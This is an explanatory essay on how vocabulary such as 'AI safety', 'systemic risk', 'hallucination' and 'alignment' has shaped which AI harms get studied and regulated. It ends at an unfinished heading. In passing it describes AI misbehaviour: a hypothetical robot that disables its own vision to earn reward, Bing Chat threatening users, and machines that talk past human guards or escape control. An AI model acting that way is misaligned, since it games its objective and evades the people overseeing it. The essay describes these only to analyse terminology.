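# How industry vocabulary has shaped what counts as AI safety

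## How a word can change which risks get attention

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field disagree about which harms it includes, and the disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Terms such as "alignment", "red-teaming", "guardrails" and "trustworthy AI" appear in company policies, research papers and statutes, often with a different meaning in each. These differences matter most when someone has to act on a definition, because a tester or regulator will look for the harms it covers and may never look for others.

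The phrase "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act is an example. The Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) carry systemic risk, including assessing and reducing that risk. The legal definition mentions harm to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, but it also ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In March 2025 the independent experts drafting a Code of Practice, a voluntary manual for complying with the Act, took this to mean that a risk was systemic only if it arose from capabilities at that level. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes the resulting draft, which made assessment compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological,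 radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, which also included privacy and child sexual abuse material.

The drafters' stated reason was that other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, would deal with these risks better. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, disagreed. According to its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), most of the AI Act's other fundamental-rights duties apply to finished AI systems, not to the underlying models, and the risk assessments in the EU's Digital Services Act bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also disputed the drafters' reading, citing research in which larger models understood African-American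 English better but showed more prejudice against it. That would make at least one kind of discrimination a product of advancing capability. The legislators who had negotiated the Act protested to the responsible European Commissioner, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), that they had never intended this narrowing.

In the final text of July 2025, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* still requires companies that sign up to assess the same four risks if they have a model with systemic risk. Discrimination and privacy are among the examples a company draws on when it compiles its own list of further risks.

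The people in this dispute were arguing over what two words covered. None of them had invented a new danger or discovered that an old one had gone away. How far do such words determine which AI harms people study, test for and write laws about, and how much have AI companies shaped what the words mean?

### The groups whose words compete

Many of the researchers who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, use "AI safety" mostly for catastrophes that future systems might cause. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against this usage because it leaves bias, misinformation and privacy at the margins of the field. Those are the main subjects of AI ethics researchers, who study harms that existing systems already cause.

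Safety engineers use a definition from outside AI. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines something as safe when it carries no intolerable risk, where risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Governments also choose the words used in statutes and in the names of public institutes, and they can change them quickly.

These groups overlap, and they can sincerely agree on a word while disagreeing about nearly everything it stands for. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) explains this using political philosophy's distinction between a concept, which is a general idea that most people can accept, such as justice, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of that idea. Almost everyone in the field accepts the concept of AI safety but they disagree about which conception is right. When a law or a test adopts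 one group's conception, that group gains something that agreement on the concept would not have given it.

### Coining, adopting and redefining

People can shape a word by coining it (using it first for something), adopting it (taking it over from others who already use it), or redefining it (changing what it covers). To show that someone coined a word, we need to find its earliest use, but to show that someone redefined it, we need two definitions from different dates and some reason to think that people followed the later one.

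Critics who call a term "industry-coined" often have evidence only that industry adopted it. Popular accounts trace "hallucination", the common word for a false or invented statement by a language model (a system that generates text by predicting likely continuations), to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) finds the word in 1982 work on text processing, where it meant a complete misreading that a program produced with no sign that anything was wrong. In 1985 and 1999, image-processing researchers used it for picture detail that they wanted because it was sometimes useful, even though it was literally false. Computer scientists had thus introduced the word several times, in different senses, decades before any AI company made it famous.

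According to LaCroix and colleagues, university researcher John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth and to set his approach apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Self-interest therefore influenced the naming of AI before the present industry existed.

A company can also gain from a definition without coining a term, because whoever writes the specification for a service also decides which services meet it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend harmonised terminology for their field and specifications for top-tier security red-teaming, in which people test a system by acting as its adversaries. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming, and they acknowledge in their disclosure statement that the recommendations could enlarge the firm's market. The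 research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for any resulting bias, and the recommendations may well be sound.

### Concept creep

Meanings can widen without anybody planning it. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam used that term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts, and examined abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. The creep is horizontal when people extend a concept to new kinds of harm, and vertical when they extend it to milder ones.

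The meaning of "bullying" expanded in both ways. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021), psychologists in the 1970s used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It then expanded horizontally to include adults in workplaces, shunning, and conduct online. It expanded vertically as the original conditions were dropped one by one, so that a single act could count, or an unintended one, or one aimed at somebody of equal or greater power.

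The evidence for concept creep is good but uneven. Haslam and colleagues summarise an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which several harm-related words became more frequent and some broadened in meaning. "Addiction", for example, came to refer less to substances and more to behaviours such as gaming. But a meta-analysis of successive editions of the American diagnostic manual for mental disorders, from 1980 to 2013, found no general loosening of criteria, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some other diagnoses did expand. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* points out that meanings can also contract, when people stop applying a word to less severe cases. In AI, Fearnley and Habli (2025) find in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has crept in both directions,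 whereas the EU negotiators complained that its meaning had contracted.

Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, proposes that certain words steer a community's limited funding, time and space through emotion and commitment. She doubts that giving a word a broader meaning does this by changing what people are able to think, since Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes and do not confuse them. An alarming word can make people notice a problem and tell others about it, but appealing to emotion is unreliable because the same word can provoke disgust or defensiveness, which makes people turn away.

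When people have promised to act on a problem, widening what the term for it covers widens what they have to act on, regardless of how they feel about it. Suppose a university has publicly promised to act on sexual harassment. Once people accept that the term covers conduct it did not cover before, the rector has to deal with that conduct too. Kitsik explains research on compulsive gambling in the same way. Psychologists were already committed to studying addiction, so when gambling came to count as an addiction, they were committed to studying it too. An institute's founding documents that mention "AI safety", or a statute that obliges companies to assess "systemic risk", create similar commitments, so a change in what either term covers redirects resources that somebody has already promised.

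### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

Besides creep, in which one meaning stretches, a word can have several related senses at once, which linguists call polysemy. LaCroix and colleagues say that most polysemy is innocent, because ordinary language could not do without it. They call it strategic when speakers benefit from having more than one sense in play. A strategically polysemous word differs from what political theory calls an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning has become indeterminate (as some have said of "alignment"), because each of its senses is definite enough.

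The term "glosslighting" blends "glossary" and "gaslight". It describes a speaker using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while the audience hears the familiar one. The speaker can then disown what the audience heard by pointing to the technical definition.

In everyday and clinical use, "hallucination" means, roughly, perceiving something that is not there, so it implies a perceiver. In technical use it means erroneous or fabricated output. A language model that produces a fictitious citation has generated a sequence of words that was statistically likely given its training data. It has no perceptual system, so it has not misperceived anything. The press uses the everyday sense, as in the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans", which invites readers to think of models as another kind of mind. If someone objects that models have no minds to hallucinate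 with, a researcher can answer that the term only ever meant a kind of statistical error.

On this account, the word draws attention away from the mechanism. The 1982 work treated such errors as a limit on the whole system's robustness, and even suggested that the program would do better to produce no analysis at all. LaCroix and colleagues argue that present usage makes them seem exceptional or fixable. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for this word consists mainly of headlines set beside technical definitions, which is enough to show that speakers can make the retreat but not how often they do.

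LaCroix and colleagues caution that the "strategic" in "strategic polysemy" does not require an intent to deceive. It refers to the foreseeable effects of an ambiguous word and the institutional rewards for using it, and a speaker who sincerely holds to one sense can still contribute. The paper is not quite consistent on this, since an earlier passage defines strategic polysemy by the speaker's intention to convey distinct senses. The looser definition is easier to apply because people seldom record their motives, but it covers a great deal, since most technical terms that come from ordinary language will foreseeably mislead somebody. LaCroix and colleagues object to the narrower case in which some audiences are systematically misled and the speakers can disclaim responsibility.

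There is a good case for imprecise terms, and their critics concede part of it. Sciences normally start from inexact everyday words, and a shared metaphor can be fruitful, as "reward" was in exchanges between machine learning and neuroscience. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) goes further, noting that scholars in law, sociology and the arts treat ambiguity as a resource that leaves room for competing values. Groups with different aims can work together under an open-ended term, and fixing its meaning may break up the coalition. Fixing a contested meaning is also an exercise of power, which counts against the assumption that precise definitions are the neutral remedy.

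The strength of this reply depends on whether the groups know that they differ. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) builds on the sociological idea of a boundary object, a concept flexible enough for several communities to use and stable enough to connect them. The paper distinguishes genuine boundary objects, where communities cooperate while aware that they read the term differently, from counterfeit ones, where each side believes that the other shares its reading. "Systemic risk" in the AI Act seems closer to a counterfeit. Negotiators and drafters worked from the same text, and the gap between their readings apparently became clear only when the drafters had to turn the text into a list of compulsory assessments.

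### Four questions to ask of a term

A term's definition can change while the work done under it stays the same, or the reverse. It therefore helps to ask separately what each term's definition covers, what practice the term names, what people measure or require under it, and which risks no longer get attention.

The final Code's definition of "systemic risk" covers more than companies are certain to test for. The definition still looks broad, with five types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, although it makes being "specific to high-impact capabilities" an essential characteristic. In practice, a company identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds protections if they are not. The Code requires rigorous tests of the model for the risks the company has identified, in most cases with outside evaluators as well, but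 only the four specified risks are certain to reach that stage. Discrimination is not one of the four. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that may give rise to systemic risk, but it does not guarantee that anybody will test for it.

The definition also affects who has duties. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, because they saw the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of "systemic risk."

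### Why a shift in attention is not proof

When an organisation changes its vocabulary and its work then changes too, the new word may have caused the change. It is just as possible that a new government or director wanted different work and chose a name to announce it. In 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime at the same time, so the timing does not show whether the name itself affected the institute's work.

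A name can also change more than the work does. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dropped "Safety" from the title of its AI Safety Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of the Trump administration's wider shift in approach. NIST says that the new name reflects the group's enlarged goals and that much of the earlier work will continue. If so, the goals changed before the name did. Haslam and colleagues raise a similar possibility for concept creep, where a real decline in violence may have led people to apply old words to lesser harms.

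A single case rarely shows whether a word changed which risks got attention. Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that professed love for a journalist and threatened users within days of its launch in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that a statistical description would have drawn attention to other remedies, such as software that detects drift in the model's output. But they admit that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering decisions, and that a limit on length makes sense under either description. Kitsik is equally careful about her two routes, and regards it as an empirical question whether a word keeps its emotional force when its meaning widens, and whether institutions go on honouring a commitment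 that has grown.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar bodies where only some changed their terms, or from documents in which officials give the definition as their reason for a decision. The EU Code comes close to the second kind, because its rule for sorting harms includes the drafters' reading of "systemic risk". But the drafters may have wanted a short list first and then found a reading that supported it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suspect pressure from companies, and report that an unnamed participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing the demands on AI firms so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. That single remark is compatible with either the reading or the wish for a short list having come first.

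## AI safety: from preventing accidents to a label for many harms

Engineers defined safety as the absence of intolerable risk long before anyone applied the word to AI. Fearnley and Habli explain that the harms considered are usually those to human health, property and the environment. Since engineers can rarely remove all risk, someone has to judge how much is acceptable for a given use. This definition underlies IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Companies often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

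Safety engineers worked mainly on direct, physical harms such as burns, broken bones and deaths. They also counted severe psychological injury as harm, and studied mental overload where it could cause accidents, such as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions. A hiring program that discriminated against women would have been at most a peripheral concern for them.

### How the term reached AI

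The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) says one of its computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, "literally coined" the term "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) traces it to a paper he published in 2011. The university employs him and the foundation was giving him a prize, and neither source mentions a search for earlier uses. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering" for machines of roughly human ability or above. They took the name and the ambition from engineering, and hoped for mathematically provable safety. But their central problem, which no industrial standard had addressed, was a machine clever enough to talk its way past any human guard.

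Others who feared such a machine used different words. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, wrote about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that on the whole benefits humanity. By 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared, some of Yudkowsky's colleagues found the phrase embarrassing. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI wrote that it sounded whimsical and made people think of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO. He preferred "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad, human-like abilities), or "AI safety" for audiences who did not know the abbreviation. He observed that governments like to say they are paying to keep the public safe. A commenter who had discussed these risks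 with parts of the UK government agreed, and said that "friendly AI" would have undermined his case there.

Another commenter called "safe" a "technophobic codeword". The commenter argued that people who liked technology had heard the word from campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified food, and would take it as a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. Muehlhauser replied that nobody objects to "computer security", which implies reasonable protection rather than perfection.

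Money helped to spread the term in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, records that Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, after a conference in Puerto Rico that January. The institute's call for proposals asked for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". By August, its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) was describing the 37 winners as "AI safety research teams". In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, warns that the *Terminator* scenario distracts from the real issues.

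### Accidents in machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) gave "AI safety" a meaning that ordinary machine-learning researchers could use. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and one at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. The six treated the term as the public's name for reducing the risk of accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results when designers choose the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make other errors in building it.

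They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns points when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to distinguish rubbish from people's belongings, but cannot ask about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
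- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office and uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer has specified the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but checking the robot's behaviour against it takes too many resources to do often. The last two problems come from the learning process, because the robot has to experiment or because its training did not prepare it for its surroundings.

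The vase example shows how this approach turned a general worry into a research task. A designer can deduct points for breaking the vase but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a penalty for any change to the environment, but a robot with that penalty would also resist changes made by people or nature. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing may itself be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers could and did study these problems without assuming anything about superintelligence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simulated test environments in which one task is to cross a space without doing anything irreversible.

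The definition excluded privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and economic policy, which Amodei and colleagues listed as related problems and called urgent but did not pursue. In an interview that August, Amodei traced his interest in safety to speech recognisers that failed on accented speech and to Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas (Conn, 2016). Both failures were accidents under the paper's definition but also fairness problems, so the boundary between accidents and related problems was less clear than the list suggests.

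Not everyone adopted the new meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* lists the five problems but introduces AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from AGI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey of the field had gone further than Amodei and colleagues, widening "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

### Was the broad label a bid for legitimacy?

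David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Amodei and colleagues thanked for his feedback, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026) that people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. They wanted to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include such things as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thinks the plan partly succeeded but diluted the term. When Krueger became a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a phrase people had popularised to counter this dilution.

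Other people in the same circles noticed the change. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a forum post, describes "AI safety" as having come to mean ethical and security concerns in general. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a researcher often described as working on AI safety declines the label, partly because people take it to mean that a harmless but useless machine would count as success. Krueger says that "AI safety" has since become shorthand for work on existential risk again, although it still covers more than that.

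Amodei gave a different account in a 2016 interview with Conn. He said that he had found research on accidents scattered across unconnected literatures, much of it older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system people were actually building. The paper was meant for the "middle space" between these two bodies of work. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), likewise described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". By this account, the paper was about everyday failures and did not use them as a respectable cover for something else.

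Some evidence supports Krueger. Muehlhauser openly sought a name that would impress researchers and officials, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, had a grant from the programme that Musk funded. But Muehlhauser wanted to rename the subject, not broaden it. Krueger presents the motive as his own view, about ten years later, while Amodei was publicly promoting a paper that needed to sound moderate. The record shows that some people chose the word to gain legitimacy, but not that they added self-driving cars for the same reason.

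### How far the meaning has spread

Fearnley and Habli compare the use of "safety" with its engineering definition and find that the term has broadened to include systemic injustice. The UK's AI Safety Institute counted a system's influence on democracy, its biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2023 for a definition broad enough to include both self-driving car crashes and poor labour practices among AI's suppliers.

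They treat existential risk as a second horizontal extension because, in their view, it goes beyond physical harm to include the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. Extinction alone might seem to be covered already, as the most extreme harm to human health.

The vertical spread concerns milder harms to health. Safety engineers looked for trauma or burnout, and researchers now also look for anxiety, loneliness, emotional dependence on chatbots and compulsive use of social media. Some have proposed a mental-health benchmark (a standardised test) for language models. Fearnley and Habli attribute this spread partly to the technology. A chatbot can adapt what it writes to one person's weaknesses, so an effect that is mild for most users may be serious for a vulnerable one.

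Their examples show how much "safety" now covers, but "creep" is a misleading description of how the word came to cover so much. In AI, the existential meaning was among the earliest. Yampolskiy and Fox were writing about superhuman machines years before *Concrete Problems* used the example of a cleaning robot. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, not just an earlier period with a later one. They do not count how often people use each meaning, so the speed of the change remains unknown. The milder harms fit "creep" better, since few people confided in chatbots a decade ago.

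Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the wider meaning. It encourages companies and regulators to consider harms together, including how they interact and where reducing one means accepting more of another. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, and most of the literature on them still concerns physical harm. If "safe" can mean many things, developers have to state which harms their argument covers and who is protected.

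Using "safety" so broadly has caused disputes within the field. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers resent the attention to existential risk and do not want their work associated with movements such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. A vague concept also makes it harder to design tests or to see when safety conflicts with another goal, and it helps developers pass off general improvements in capability as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, though the disputes have already happened and better safety cases are still mostly a hope.

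### The meaning that came from "trust and safety"

At social media companies, "trust and safety" teams write and enforce rules about what users may post, including rules on harassment, fraud and sexual material. Chatbots raise a similar question about the text that a company's own model produces, and the existing categories were already available. Fearnley and Habli cite a 2024 proposal for AI safety benchmarks that cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content, all familiar categories in content moderation. In this sense, a chatbot is safe if it does not produce objectionable material, and a tester can check that without finding out whether anyone was hurt.

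Companies also combined the two kinds of work within their teams. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its Trust and Safety team.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers and then trust and safety teams did the foundational work in AI safety, always with a broad idea of safety, and that the UK government later tried to narrow it. Albergotti writes that for most of the preceding decade only a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase, while people studying bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. The early papers support him on how the phrase was used, since Amodei and colleagues expressly put fairness outside their subject. Nelson has a better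 case about the work itself, because Amodei and colleagues also cite a substantial literature on discrimination, privacy and abuse. That research aimed to prevent harm from AI, whatever it was called.

### The dispute over scope

By March 2024, some people feared that political disputes over content rules would spread to the rest of AI safety. Google's Gemini model had just produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly are different problems and need different names. He also guessed that researchers on bias were widening the term "AI safety" to end work on extinction, but he offered no evidence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to spread the term through its grants, advised people to name the specific danger they meant, such as deepfakes.

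Albergotti compared the situation to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain redundant workers and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is a good warning to anyone drafting an agency's mandate, because an agency has limited staff and budget. It is less convincing about a field of research, where people can specialise in different problems, as dermatologists and heart surgeons do within medicine.

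His prediction that the word would become a partisan target has proved more accurate. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction too, which led to some rebranding as "AI security". A narrower term might also have become a target, because existential risk attracted hostility too.

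Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Conn's 2016 interview recalls. In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. During the summit, Ng's *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025) proposed dropping the term. Ng argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. He preferred "responsible AI", which would place the duty on the people who build and use applications. He also said that the 2023 summit had slowed European AI development by wasting time on science fiction, but gave no evidence of a slowdown.

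Ng's argument works well for harms that come from how software is used. When someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a real person, the software may be doing exactly what its designers intended. But Ng concedes that a badly built aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Several of the problems in *Concrete Problems* are likewise faults in how a system is built. A speech recogniser that fails on unfamiliar accents will do so however responsibly its owner behaves, and a system can game its objective without anyone telling it to cheat. Yampolskiy makes a related point in the University of Louisville's article, where he says that a hammer makes no decisions, whereas advanced AI systems increasingly act on their own. Replacing "safety" with "responsibility" would therefore shift attention from faults that only a model's developer can correct to the companies and people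 who apply the model.

Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reach the opposite conclusion in *What Is AI Safety?*. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would include work on bias and privacy as well as terrorism and loss of control. It would mostly exclude worthwhile research with other aims, such as work on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate or how AI might improve political representation.

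They compare this definition with two narrower ones and ask which best explains what the field's existing research has in common, and which would do most to reduce harm. They argue that restricting AI safety to future catastrophes would exclude much of the field's technical work, which consists of experiments on existing models. It would also separate problems with a common cause, such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions, which a language model can produce because its training data contained both. Restricting the field to the methods of safety engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals for licensing powerful models.

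A larger field might give less attention to catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority, and that work on them would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is persuasive as an account of what the research has in common. Their practical argument is weaker because it assumes what it needs to show. They imagine a research community that funds projects strictly by how much harm each is expected to prevent, which would naturally do well at preventing harm. Real funders and companies also prefer work that is cheap, measurable or good for their reputation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a definition limited to future catastrophes would let developers talk about safety while resisting regulation, but a developer could do the same under a broad definition by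 filtering out swear words.

They also recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Google's reorganisation superficially resembles this change, but its benefit depends on whether the merged team examines more kinds of harm or only applies the rules it already had.

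## Alignment: from controlling superintelligence to training products

MIRI also came to "alignment" while looking for a better name than "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, recalls that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, suggested the term to the institute in 2014. By Bensinger's account, MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The drafts show when the wording changed, but the account of Russell's role relies on Bensinger's memory. Christiano recalls first meeting the word in Russell's phrase "value alignment", which is consistent with that account. The phrase meant roughly that an AI system's objectives should match humanity's values.

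MIRI originally called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Yudkowsky, Christiano and others used it in work on the risks of highly advanced AI. Academics and company researchers picked it up over the next few years. AI companies therefore adopted the term from others, though they may have redefined it.

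Yudkowsky thought the alternatives to "alignment" were worse. "The control problem", Bostrom's name for the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, sounded adversarial to him, as if a rocket were already heading the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up, because staying up is part of what a bridge is for.

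### Intent alignment and the broad definition

Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" for the whole subject of developing advanced machines so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano called his own subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI. He used the term more narrowly, for the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators want, which people now call intent alignment. By this definition, an assistant that tries to book the flight its user asked for but gets the date wrong is not misaligned.

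Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's definition includes almost everything. Most people who work on AI think their work makes good outcomes more likely, so most of them could say they work on alignment. The definition would include all AI ethics research and all work on making systems more capable, if these help, as well as teaching a system about politics so that it does not start a war by accident. Christiano thought researchers should name the problem they want to work on, because defining alignment as whatever really matters invites an endless argument about what the word refers to.

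Another researcher replied that the broad meaning came first and that Christiano had caused the confusion by giving an existing term a narrower second meaning. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky's definition was older than he had thought, but denied that people had ever agreed on it. He began saying "intent alignment" when he meant his own definition. The age of Yudkowsky's definition does not answer Christiano's objection that it is unhelpful.

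Neither man's definition was only about extinction. People in online forums complained that AI companies had corrupted the word "alignment", which they said used to mean stopping AI from killing everyone. Christiano answered that it had never meant that. One of the critics conceded the point about definitions but maintained that their community's discussions of alignment had usually been about existential risk. Both can be right, since people may use a broad term mainly to discuss one of the problems it covers.

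### How alignment became part of making a product

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text from the internet. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger describes how people got it to translate by typing "strawberry" and "orange" with their French equivalents, then "apple". The model continued the pattern with "pomme". GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did later, but it did not follow instructions, so users had to find clever ways to set up the text. Krueger writes that problems he had worked on for years, and that other researchers had dismissed as nonsense, became central to AI almost overnight.

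OpenAI's solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano had helped to develop. It had three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request and people rank them. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such rankings to predict which answers people will prefer.
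3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI observed that large language models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. They described this as the models being "not aligned with their users". Their main result was that people judging the answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so alignment training had done more to satisfy the judges than making a model over a hundred times larger.

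Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in 2021 that a language model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that many researchers default to this formula and rarely ask whether their datasets and tests capture the three traits. The formula also made usefulness part of alignment, so a company could describe a better product as a better aligned one. In the older debates, people had assumed that developers would make their machines useful for commercial reasons, and had worried about what else the machines might do.

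Whether OpenAI redefined "alignment" depends on why GPT-3 failed. Christiano distinguished between teaching a model to understand instructions, which he would call improving its capability, and training it to follow instructions it already understands, which he would call alignment. Much of OpenAI's work was alignment in this sense, because GPT-3 had abilities that it did not use when asked. But a model can also give an untruthful answer because it does not know the true one, and Ouyang and colleagues counted untruthfulness as a failure of alignment without separating the two causes. Krueger describes the same shift more generally, saying that researchers started to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want, when it had meant getting them to *want* to do what we want.

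The product sense of "alignment" can extend to a customer's mood. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to find points in past ChatGPT conversations where the user's sentiment got worse, then judge whether misaligned behaviour by ChatGPT might explain the change. OpenAI says it does not train its models to maximise good moods and uses the method only to choose which conversations to examine more closely. This is a sensible way to find faults in a chatbot, but it is very different from controlling superintelligence.

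Smart and colleagues make the more basic complaint that RLHF substitutes preferences for values. When someone picks the better of two answers, the developer treats the choice as evidence of what that person values, an assumption that comes from economics. But people may prefer an answer because it flatters them or saves them trouble, and their choice does not show the reason. Most of the 94 papers on value alignment that Smart and colleagues read do not define "values".

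Governments have nevertheless used the term when buying AI products and funding research. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives, and chose them because Anthropic said its training method made them value-aligned. Nobody had independently evaluated that claim. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a £15 million Alignment Project. A term with so many meanings can therefore help a company win a contract and a researcher win a grant for work that may have little in common.

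### Whose values go into the data

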